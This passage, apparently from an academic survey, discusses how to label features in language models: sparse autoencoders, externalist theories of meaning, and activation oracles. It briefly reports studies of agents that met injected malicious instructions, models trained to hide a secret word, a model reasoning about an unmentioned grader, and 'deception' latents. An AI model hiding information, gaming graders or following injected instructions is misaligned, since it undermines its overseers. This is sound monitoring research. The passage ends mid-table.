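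The choice of probe is another possible cause. The detector fitted on plain statements did badly in the lie-detector study, and Sturgeon and colleagues used a similar one. Theirs worked well on chat text at layer 56 (0.92) but was at chance in layers 24 to 30, so its poor results elsewhere may come from reading an earlier layer. Applying the new probe from the lie-detector study after every turn of the chakras conversation would test this directly. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and left longer conversations to future work.

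### Sparse autoencoders and the order of tokens

Lampinen and colleagues think their results are also a warning about sparse autoencoders, because researchers usually assume that a latent means the same thing throughout a text. But their experiments used probes, not latents. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) addresses latents, and shows that the usual training objective for sparse autoencoders treats the tokens of a text as unrelated.

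The objective adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty $\lambda R(\mathbf{z}_t)$ for every token $t$, where $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the list of latent strengths. In Bayesian terms, minimising this sum is the same as finding the most probable strengths, given the activations and a prior assumption about which strengths are likely. A sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities:

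$$P(\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(\mathbf{z}_t)}$$

Under this prior, knowing which latents are active at one token doesn't help predict which will be active at the next, and the expected number of active latents stays the same throughout a text. But Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variation in a real activation, and that activations become more complex as a text goes on.

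They also prove that limiting how many latents can be active at once can split up a smooth pattern. If the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle and the autoencoder may use only one latent at a time, it has to cut the circle into arcs and give each arc its own latent. Two activations just on either side of a cut are almost identical but share no latent. A researcher who saw one latent replace the other during a conversation might think that the model now represented something new, even though the activation had hardly changed.

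The prior is weaker evidence about the latents themselves. It means that training doesn't reward a latent for staying active from one token to the next, but a latent can still do so because the activations already contain information from earlier tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports that after a latent in an ordinary dictionary has been active, later activations stay aligned with its direction for a while, and that this alignment fades faster if the text consists of sentences from unrelated documents.

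### Autoencoders that take earlier text into account

Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation into two parts, $\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x}_{p,t} + \mathbf{x}_{n,t}$. An attention mechanism predicts $\mathbf{x}_{p,t}$ from earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder describes what is new, $\mathbf{x}_{n,t}$. Their method reconstructs activations of Gemma 2 2B about as accurately as ordinary autoencoders.

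They tested it on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" looks like a noun but is the verb. When they grouped the words of each sentence by the similarity of their latents, the groups from ordinary autoencoders matched the misleading reading, while those from the predictable part matched the correct one. In 50 short stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens within the same event and different across events. Its similarity to the slowly changing part of the model's activations was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary autoencoders. An ordinary dictionary can therefore miss contextual information that the model has, and its labels will then omit it.

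*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary design but changes the training. A fifth of the latents are reserved for high-level information and trained to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different ones on unrelated texts. The other latents represent whatever remains. On Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructions and automatic label scores were about as good as those of ordinary dictionaries. The high-level latents were better at revealing the subject of an exam question, and steering with them damaged the text's coherence less.

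Bhalla and colleagues also joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active latents changed at the boundaries between passages, and their labels matched the passages. A few latents stayed active in the next, unrelated passage, perhaps because the model still held information about the earlier one.

Both methods decide in advance which part of the description should change slowly. Luo and colleagues let the autoencoder learn this separately for each latent:

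$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the new activation of latent $j$ at token $t$, $h_j^{(t)}$ is the running value that the decoder uses, and $\lambda_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. If the latent receives no new activation, its running value halves in about 7 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.9$ and in about 69 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.99$.

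Most latents were fast, and a small number were slow. The slow latents tracked the subject of a text well, but their labels were less accurate. For Gemma 2 2B, the labels of the slowest 1% scored 0.79 on an automatic test, compared with 0.89 for the fastest half. The fast latents tended to respond to nouns or fragments of words, and the slow ones to punctuation and conjunctions. A standard label is written from the tokens on which a latent is most active, so it may miss what a slow latent tracks.

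Luo and colleagues also tried a safety application, using records of an AI agent that had encountered a malicious instruction in a web page or an email and had not carried it out. A probe using the fast latents detected the instruction best at the end of the suspicious text, but its accuracy later fell towards chance. The slow latents still gave a clearer signal than the other methods up to 350 tokens later. Gemma 2 2B processed these records as an outside monitor, so the experiment doesn't show that such latents influence the agent itself.

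The label for a slow latent should describe a stretch of text rather than a single token. Just after a change of subject, a "genetics" latent may still have a high value from the earlier text, so "this passage has recently been about genetics" would be a more accurate label than "genetics". A latent that stays active also may not keep the same meaning. None of these three groups tested its latents on conversations like the one about chakras, in which the same direction came to favour the opposite answers.

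## Whether meaning depends on the world outside the network

All the experiments so far examined the network itself: what activates a feature, what else is active with it, and what changes when a researcher removes it. Externalists hold that even a complete set of such measurements could fail to determine what a feature means, because meaning depends partly on history or surroundings.

### Water, arthritis and a beaver's tail

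Hilary Putnam published the best-known argument for externalism in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart, a speaker on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth both say "water". Putnam holds that the first speaker's word refers to H₂O and the duplicate's to XYZ. If the two speakers are the same inside, the difference in reference must come from their surroundings.

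Tyler Burge made a similar argument in 1979 about a speaker's community. In his example, a patient tells a doctor that the arthritis in their joints has spread to their thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, so the patient had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and past, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in the thigh. There the same words express a true belief about a different condition.

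In Ruth Millikan's version, function depends on history. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but pumping is their function because it explains how past hearts kept animals alive. Millikan applies the same idea to signals. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger even when a beaver slaps by mistake. This provides a standard of error, which Dretske's definition of information lacks. A "cat" feature that activates on foxes at dusk would misrepresent the foxes if cats explain why the feature exists.

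Fodor objected that evolutionary history doesn't settle what a signal means either. A frog snaps at flies, but if all the small, dark, flying things in its pond are flies, its history fits "fly" and "small, dark, flying thing" equally well. Millikan answers by looking at what benefits from the signal that triggers the snap. Snapping helped past frogs only when it brought them food, so the signal means something like "frog food". Applying this answer to a neural network requires saying what the network's features were for.

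### Credit scores and stop signs

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that the content of AI systems needs an externalist explanation. Their main example is SmartCredit, an invented neural network that gives a loan applicant a score of 550. On their account, the score is about creditworthiness because the network was trained on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored and because the bank uses it to decide on loans, not because of anything in its connection weights. With other training data, the same initial program could have learned to assess people's political views. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content inside a network to chemically analysing banknotes to find out why they are valuable.

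They suggest that some human visual experiences represent faces partly because recognising faces helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. On this view, certain neurons are face detectors because of their history and purpose as well as their computation.

The same reasoning applies to mistakes. Suppose a network learns to recognise stop signs from two piles of photographs, one with signs and one without. It actually detects some complicated property that separates the piles, and a few bits of coloured tape on a sign may change its answer. When that happens, the network has failed to recognise a stop sign if its content depends on its training and purpose, but it has correctly detected the complicated property if its content depends only on what activates it.

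Cappelen and Dever conclude that content "cannot be found by looking at the internal computational structure". That conclusion is too strong for individual features. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit and asks what its output, 13,483, means. We can learn from the network's history what the final score is about, but not whether this neuron deals with income or late payments. Researchers still have to find out what the neuron responds to and what it does. Cappelen and Dever also allow that a system's internal state may partly determine content. Researchers could then use the network's history to choose between labels that fit the measurements equally well.

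### Can training connect a feature to the world?

SmartCredit learned from records of real people's finances, whereas many language models learn only from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the numbers inside such a model can be about anything except text. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for this. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

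Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a language model could meet the information condition through the people who wrote its training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. A language model could likewise get information about uranium from what people have written.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) points out a difficulty with connections of this kind. People often write about absent, past or fictional things, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. But text can carry information about coconuts in general, such as that they grow on palm trees.

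The selection condition is harder to meet. Training resembles selection, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues, because it keeps changes to the weights that reduce the model's errors. But in ordinary training, an error is a wrong prediction of the next token, which concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true. An internal state that helps the model give true answers then persists because it carries information about the world. In a 2026 blog post, they add more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the position helps a model predict the next move.

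Human feedback raises the frog problem again. People reward answers that seem true to them, so the training history fits "true" and "what the raters would accept" equally well wherever the two coincide. The same kind of confusion affected the truth probes in the previous section. A defender can reply, following Millikan, that the content depends on what explains the raters' approval. If they looked up the capital of France, they approved the answer because it was true. This reply is much weaker for questions that raters cannot check.

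Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, objected that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for content, a thermostat-like device has content too. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some internal states are about things in the world, which is all a label needs. They could accept that a controller has very simple content.

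On a selection account, no latent of the GPT-2 with random weights represented anything, however well its label scored, because no training had shaped that network. It is also doubtful that the latents that hardly ever recur between dictionaries represent anything. A trained model's predictions barely depend on them, so their contribution probably doesn't explain why training shaped the weights as it did.

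Responding to photographs doesn't automatically connect the Golden Gate Bridge latent to the actual bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. This model would link words to sights and movements in great detail, but it would still have learned only from recordings, so it too would need the right history of selection.

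Even if features have content, it may not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training may lead a model to track aspects of the world that are useful for prediction or reward but that people have no word for, in which case no short label would be quite right.

### One gate, two functions

Externalism can apply to computation as well as to meaning. Consider an electronic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high:

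| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND, which means the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate computes OR, so the output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

Suppose the gate is used in both a safe and a burglar alarm. In the safe, each input goes high when someone turns its key, and a high output opens the bolt. It is natural to call the gate AND, since the safe opens if the first key *and* the second have turned. In the alarm, each input stays high while its door is shut, and a low output rings the bell. It is then natural to call the gate OR, since the bell rings if the first door *or* the second is open.

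Philosophers disagree about what determines which function a physical system computes. Oron Shagrir argues that a system can implement several functions at once, and that the one it computes depends on what its states represent. If representation depends on the system's surroundings, computation does too. Gualtiero Piccinini replies that a device can compute without representing anything. On his view, what it computes depends on its function within a larger mechanism, and its connections to a bolt or a bell, for example, can determine that function without appeal to meaning.

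Part of the disagreement is about whether there is anything to settle. "The bell rings if either door is open" and "the bell is silent only if both doors are shut" describe the same behaviour, so one could treat AND and OR as two notations for one operation. Shagrir's view is more attractive for explaining how the alarm detects an open door. On either view, nobody can tell which machine the gate belongs to by examining the gate alone.

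A network can contain the same ambiguity. In the recipe example, the neuron $A$ is 1 for fish in a recipe and 0 otherwise, so "fish in a recipe" is a natural label. But suppose that the only later neuron to read $A$ computes

$$R = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A)$$

$R$ is 1 whenever $A$ is 0, so the later layers receive a signal when there is no fish *or* the text isn't a recipe. A researcher who labels $A$ by the texts that activate it assumes that high means 1.

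The later layers that resolve this ambiguity are still inside the network, so the gate shows that the best description of a part can depend on what is outside that part. An externalist needs an argument like Putnam's to show that a feature's meaning depends on what is outside the whole network.

### Identical weights, different meanings

Suppose the inhabitants of Earth and Twin Earth had written the same texts, letter for letter, up to 1750. Someone trains a language model on each collection, with the same random seed and the same order of texts. Every training step uses the same numbers, so the two networks end up with identical weights. Each has a latent that is active on passages about "water". If training history fixes content, the latent in one network represents H₂O and the latent in the other represents XYZ.

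A feature's meaning can depend on the world outside the network and still be the same in every context. The Earth latent, for example, can represent H₂O every time it is active, whether in recipes, poems or reports of floods. Externalism allows a feature's meaning to differ between networks with different histories, whereas contextualism allows it to differ between prompts in the same network.

Contextualism can also be true without externalism. In the recipe example, what $d$ stands for depends on $c$, which is inside the network.

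Both views could be true. In their 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a prompt with a few worked examples can give a model a new function for as long as the prompt lasts, such as turning the names of colours into correct colour codes. If they are right, part of the history that fixes content happens during the conversation, and a direction could acquire content and lose it afterwards. A critic could say that the prompt doesn't select anything, since it leaves the weights unchanged and only draws on abilities learned in training. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research that likens learning from a prompt to a temporary round of training.

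Externalism does imply that researchers cannot determine a latent's label from activations alone. Every activation, ablation and steering result would be the same in the Earth network and its twin, so no experiment on either network could show whether its latent represents H₂O or XYZ. To find out, researchers would have to know where the training text came from.

A developer who wants to predict what the two networks will write can label both latents "water", because they will always behave in the same way. The difference in what the latents refer to matters when someone uses the label to draw a conclusion about the world. For example, a model might learn from the records of a hospital where doctors use "arthritis" broadly, as in Burge's second community. The label "arthritis" might predict a latent's activity perfectly, but a doctor from elsewhere who read it in the usual sense would misunderstand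 the patients' recorded diagnoses.

### Content from internal role

A thought experiment by Donald Davidson casts doubt on theories that make meaning depend on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates *Swampman*, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. Swampman talks and acts like the original but has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. On a theory like Millikan's, nothing in Swampman's head represents anything. The AI equivalent would be a model whose weights came from a random number generator but happened to match those of a trained language model. It would answer every question as the trained model does, and every feature label would work as well for it as for the trained model.

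*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts part of this conclusion, namely that a newly created Swampman would not immediately have settled content. But content could come from learning or design as well as from evolution. If people tested the accidental network and kept it because its answers were true, they might begin to give it the history it lacked.

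Those who find this answer strange can hold that a feature's content depends only on its role inside the network. This is a version of the idea that meaning is use, limited to use within the network. On this view, the accidental network would have all the contents of the trained one, and the two "water" latents would have the same content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many systems of representations are internally coherent, and nothing in their internal relations determines which is about our world. They use Stevan Harnad's example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner could trace every connection between the words without finding out what any of them refers to.

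They make a possible exception for logical words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their roles. But the connections in a logic circuit don't determine which gates mean "and" and which mean "or", because swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND while leaving the connections unchanged. Something also has to mark one of the two values as "true", for example by making it the value that leads the system to assert a sentence.

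Defenders of internal role can agree that surroundings determine whether a latent refers to H₂O or XYZ, but reply that latents in both settings share a *narrow content*, roughly "the clear, drinkable liquid around here". Like Kaplan's character, narrow content is a rule that gives different results in different surroundings. Most labels in interpretability research need only this shared content, because they are used to predict what a network does. But "clear" and "drinkable" are also words about the world, so the defender still has to explain how internal roles alone give a feature even that much content.

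### Content from resemblance

A map represents a city partly because the arrangement of its marks matches the arrangement of the streets. *Structural correspondence* theories hold that internal states represent things in a similar way. A standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where each *place cell* is most active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so relations between the cells match relations between the places.

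Language models contain similar patterns. Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues, who gave BERT and two related models prompts containing colour words. Similar colours, such as violet and purple, tended to produce similar activations, and the arrangement of the activations had a modest but statistically significant match to a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the activations for historical events lay in chronological order along certain directions.

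The mathematician Max Newman made the classic objection in 1928: such matches are too easy to find. For example, we can pair any four latents with any four cities however we like, and call one latent "above" another if its city is further north. The latents then match the map perfectly, but only because we defined the relation that way.

*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) gives the usual reply, which it traces to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The relation must be one the system uses, as it might use distances between activations. Place cells seem to meet this condition. In several models of how rats find their way, the brain uses the connections between place cells to work out the shortest route, so the rat succeeds because the cells' arrangement matches that of the places they represent.

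Williams agrees that a correspondence has to be *exploited* in this way, and argues that this is hard to establish for a language model. Colour words follow patterns in text that partly match the relations between colours. A model that has learned these patterns will therefore also match the colours, but if only the patterns help it predict text, its correspondence with colours is a by-product. Williams concludes that language models could represent the world through structural correspondence, but only if they use the correspondence to succeed at tasks that involve the world. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of them do.

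Resemblance can also fail to determine individual labels. Suppose seven latents represent the days of the week by forming an evenly spaced ring. If every label moves on by one day, each day still has the same neighbours. The labels can start at any of the seven latents and run in either direction, so 14 labellings preserve which days are neighbours. To find the right one, a researcher needs evidence besides the ring's shape, such as which latent responds to the word "Monday".

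This theory also lets content change more easily with context. If the model in Park and colleagues' experiment used the grid to predict the next word, its activations represented positions on the grid for as long as the prompt lasted.

### Labels as a researcher's gloss

On the philosopher Frances Egan's deflationary view of representation, a computational theory describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes. Statements about what the mechanism represents are a *gloss*, which theorists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. One of Egan's examples is David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage of processing applies a mathematical filter to an image. If an identical mechanism processed sounds, it would compute the same function, and only the gloss would change.

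For a sparse autoencoder, the theory proper would consist of the latent's encoder, its direction and the weights that act on it, and the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be the gloss. Twin Earth would then pose no deep problem, because researchers could choose "H₂O", "XYZ" or just "water" depending on what they wanted to explain.

Egan's view can answer the objection that good labels are too successful to be mere glosses. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, had the effect its label suggests. The weights cause this effect, and the label only summarises a real regularity in what they do. A gloss is not arbitrary, because a label that didn't fit the latent's behaviour would be useless.

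Cappelen and Dever raise a harder problem for the related view that people should treat a network's output as evidence and not worry about its content. Suppose a light on the stop-sign detector comes on for every training photograph of a stop sign. The light is evidence of a sign in a new photograph only if there is reason to expect the same correlation there. But training shows only that *some* property separated the two piles of photographs. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a full account of when such a detector is reliable would be very close to a theory of content.

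A deflationist can answer that researchers can measure reliability without a theory of what determines content. Karne's tests on Serbian sentences, for example, didn't depend on one. But the deflationist must give up the idea that the network itself makes a mistake when a "deception" latent is active on a story about a villain. On this view, the label has only failed to do what the researcher wanted, and a novelist looking for scenes with villains might find it perfectly accurate.

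## Labels that say where they hold

If a label is a short explanation that serves a researcher's purpose, the researcher can include the limits of that purpose in the label. Such a label has three parts: what activates the feature, what changing the feature causes, and the inputs on which someone tested both.

Take the latent in Qwen3 1.7B with the label "AI self-disclaimer". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results support a longer label:

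- *Active on*: replies in which the model denies having thoughts or feelings, and introspective writing more generally.
- *Effect*: fewer disclaimers, whether one adds or subtracts the latent's direction.
- *Tested on*: questions to this model about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", at steering strengths of 500 and 1,000.

A developer who read only the short label would expect adding the direction to produce more disclaimers. The long label prevents this mistake, but the developer couldn't use it to predict what happens with weaker steering, other subjects or other models.

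### Measuring a plural feature

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, build labels like this from measurements. They studied how a small model, Pythia 70M, chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They treat the prompt as a stimulus and the next token as a response, and hold that a latent gets its meaning from its place in the causal chain between the two. They therefore write that latent 47 of the first MLP layer is "distinctively marked on animate plural noun tokens" and partly causes later verbs to be plural, instead of writing that it means "plural".

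Each half of the statement has its own metric. For the first half, they compared the latent's strengths on plural nouns, $p$, with its strengths on singular nouns, $s$, using Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(p > s) - P(p < s)$$

If the strengths are 5, 4 and 2 on three plural nouns and 3, 1 and 0 on three singular ones, the plural noun has the higher strength in eight of the nine pairs and the lower strength in one, so $\delta = (8 - 1)/9 \approx 0.78$. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept latents with $\delta$ above 0.7 or below −0.7.

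For the effect, they needed a single number, $B$, for how strongly the model prefers singular verbs. It combines the logarithm of $P(\text{singular form})/P(\text{plural form})$ over 367 pairs of verb forms. Verbs that the model is unlikely to use count for less, and the score shrinks if an intervention changes which verb the model chooses and not just its form. They then took pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of one noun, gave the latent in the plural sentence the strength it has in the singular one, and calculated

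$$\text{singularising strength} = \frac{B_{\text{changed}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

If $B$ is 1.5 for the singular sentence, −1 for the plural one and 0.5 after the change, the strength is $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$, so the latent accounts for 60% of the difference between the two sentences. Pluralising strength is calculated the same way in the other direction.

The results for two larger models show why a label should include the kind of sentence. Each model has one main latent for plural nouns in its word embeddings:

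| Noun that the verb must agree with | Gemma 2 2B, singularising | Gemma 2 2B, pluralising | Llama 3.1 8B, singularising | Llama 3.1 8B, pluralising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" in "The man in the park" | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "man" in "The man that the dog sees" | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| "dog" in "The man that the dog" | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

"Plural noun" fairly describes what activates these latents in all three rows. But changing the Llama latent on a plural noun removes a third of the preference for plural verbs in one kind of sentence and almost nine-tenths in another.

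Pythia also has a latent that can affect verb choice but doesn't always do so. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set latent 961 of the fifth MLP layer to a high value at the end of sentences like "The man that the dog sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. In unedited sentences, however, its strength depended on whether "dog", not "man", was singular or plural, so it plays no part in choosing the verb that belongs to "man". Because steering alone would have suggested the opposite, they also required that a latent's strength in unedited sentences fit its proposed role.

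Another latent helps in some sentences and causes errors in others. It promotes plural verbs when other words separate the subject from its verb, and the model copies this plural signal onto every word of the clause in between. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but the signal copied from "boys" pushes the model towards a plural. Removing the latent there strengthened the model's preference for the singular.

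This precision depends on an unusually convenient test case. English grammar determines which verb form is right, and the sentences were artificial, with every sentence in a set having the same number of tokens. Even so, designing $B$ was among the hardest parts of the work. Some of the latents behaved almost identically, so the dictionary may have split one feature into several. An equivalent of $B$ for deception would require knowing what the model would have written if it were being honest.

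### How far causal evidence reaches

Joshi and colleagues give a general reason for attaching limits to labels. They argue that a claim about a network generalises only as far as its causal evidence and assumptions allow, and they distinguish three levels of evidence, using a model's refusals of harmful requests as the example:

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
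|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go together with refusals? | One can predict refusals from this layer | Whether the layer produces them |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here affects refusals on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of attack |
| On one prompt where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in that run | Other prompts |

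The third level is easier to reach for a neural network than for most things scientists study, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But the researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed, and the results cover only the prompts that researchers have tried.

Labels are also limited by how the data varies. If a "sentiment" feature and a "topic" feature always vary together in the data, researchers can't separate them, as with Dretske's plastic spheres. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

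A study of 186 claims in 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The study classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording as well as mistaken inference.

Some researchers reply that a method needs only to succeed at well-chosen practical tasks, whatever its features represent. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. Their answer is convincing for a safety monitor, which has to work on text that its developers have never seen. It matters less to someone who steers a model to write one poem, because they can check the result by reading it.

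### Several labels for one feature

Another way to handle a label that fails in some contexts is to give the feature several labels. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sort them into five groups by meaning, and have a language model label each group. Earlier work had described one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM gave it separate labels for quantities and periods of time, for personal experiences and opinions, and for the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

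They tested each label by having a language model write texts about the concept and checking whether the feature was more active on these than on ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is chance:

| Label | GPT-2 XL neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five PRISM labels | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of the five | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Single label from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

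The best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt, even if all five are guesses. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The fair comparison for 0.85 is therefore 0.65, not 0.5, which leaves a smaller but real gain. For latents, no method did much better than chance, and the earlier method, which also uses the words a latent promotes, did at least as well as PRISM.

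The researchers chose to use five labels. For a neuron that responds to units of time, almost all of the five mentioned time, which Kopf and colleagues treat as a sign that the neuron is monosemantic. The labels also depend on the collection of text, and they describe only what activates the feature. Burnston's proposal for brain areas pairs each context with what the area does there, so labels that followed it would also have to describe what the feature does in each context.

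### Describing one activation at a time

Newer methods describe the whole activation at one point in one text instead of labelling features. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them, such as whether the text is positive. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about hidden instructions and predicting the words before or after an activation.

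*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could answer many questions by reconstructing the surrounding text and reading it. Its answers would then be correct without revealing anything else about the activation. The hardest tests therefore use facts that are not in the text. In one, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, models had learned facts about invented people, and the oracle saw only activations from a sentence containing the person's name. It was right about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence, so a reader can't tell the good answers from the bad ones.

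*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method that needs no questions. An NLA is structured like a sparse autoencoder, but with a short English text in place of the list of latents. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recover the original activation.

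Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this rewards descriptions for identifying an activation rather than for describing it correctly. "The man with the martini" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water. In three Claude models, the recovered activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, but this measure compares lists of numbers and doesn't test any claim in the descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the same point about false additions, which training doesn't penalize if the reconstruction stays the same.

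Interventions give the descriptions some support. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description mentioned ending on "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations and steered Claude with the difference. Šekrst and Geld report that Claude then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. In their view, such experiments show a causal connection but don't show that a word such as "belief" is the right one for the state.

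Descriptions of activations often contain false details. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as standard training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but contain more unsupported details. A variant that models the whole range of activations compatible with a description kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false details.

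*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3 8B, in which the text was a Korean language programme's announcement offering Cornell gift cards as a prize. A standard natural language autoencoder (NLA) described a student organisation at UC Berkeley and a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. Another NLA, trained throughout with a penalty for false claims, described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is true but would fit thousands of texts. Adding the penalty only for a short final stage of training made the claims considerably more accurate and only slightly vaguer, but the NLA then detected artificially added concepts less often.

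These checks compare a description with the text, but a claim about what the model is computing is harder to check. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false, since a model reading a recipe might, for some reason, be representing dogs. Bazzani and Mossing therefore designed tests with known answers. Qwen guessed a writer's native language better from NLA descriptions than from the writer's own essay, so the descriptions reveal information that the model has but doesn't normally use in its answers. Results were less encouraging in a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit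 to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

A description of one activation applies only to that activation's context, so none of the failures in earlier sections count against it. But it gives researchers nothing to reuse. A latent is the same direction in every text, so researchers can monitor it in new texts, ablate it, or find out that its label was wrong. If two NLA descriptions both contain the word "deception", the two activations may have nothing in common. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles don't give researchers parts they can combine or a way to build up knowledge of how a model works. Researchers can search many descriptions for a word, as Anthropic's researchers did to find cases where Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to be reasoning about a grader that nobody had mentioned, but they then have to confirm each case by other means.

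### A conclusion that rests on a label

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) shows how much can depend on a reusable label. The researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to keep its focus on focus itself, then asked whether it was conscious in that moment. In each trial they steered the model with two to four latents, chosen at random from a set with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the latents and in 16% when they amplified them.

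If the labels are true in this setting, the model's usual denials of experience involve deception or role-play, and without these it sincerely claims to have experiences. Berg and colleagues point out that if these claims were role-play, amplifying role-play should have produced more of them. They add that training models to deny experience might teach them to conceal their internal states. But the sincere answer could still be wrong, because the model may have learned from human writing to describe itself as conscious without representing this as pretence. Berg and colleagues mention this possibility and do not claim that the model is conscious.

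The latents might instead respond to deception and pretence as *subjects*, and promote related vocabulary. Amplifying them would then make the model write about illusion and simulation, and the natural way to do that in answer to this question is to deny being conscious. This fits some of the amplified replies well, such as one in which the model called itself a machine "designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and another in which it called its words a fabrication. If so, the experiment gives no evidence about which answer is sincere.

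Berg and colleagues ran three checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The same steering on 817 questions about common misconceptions | Truthfulness of 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified |
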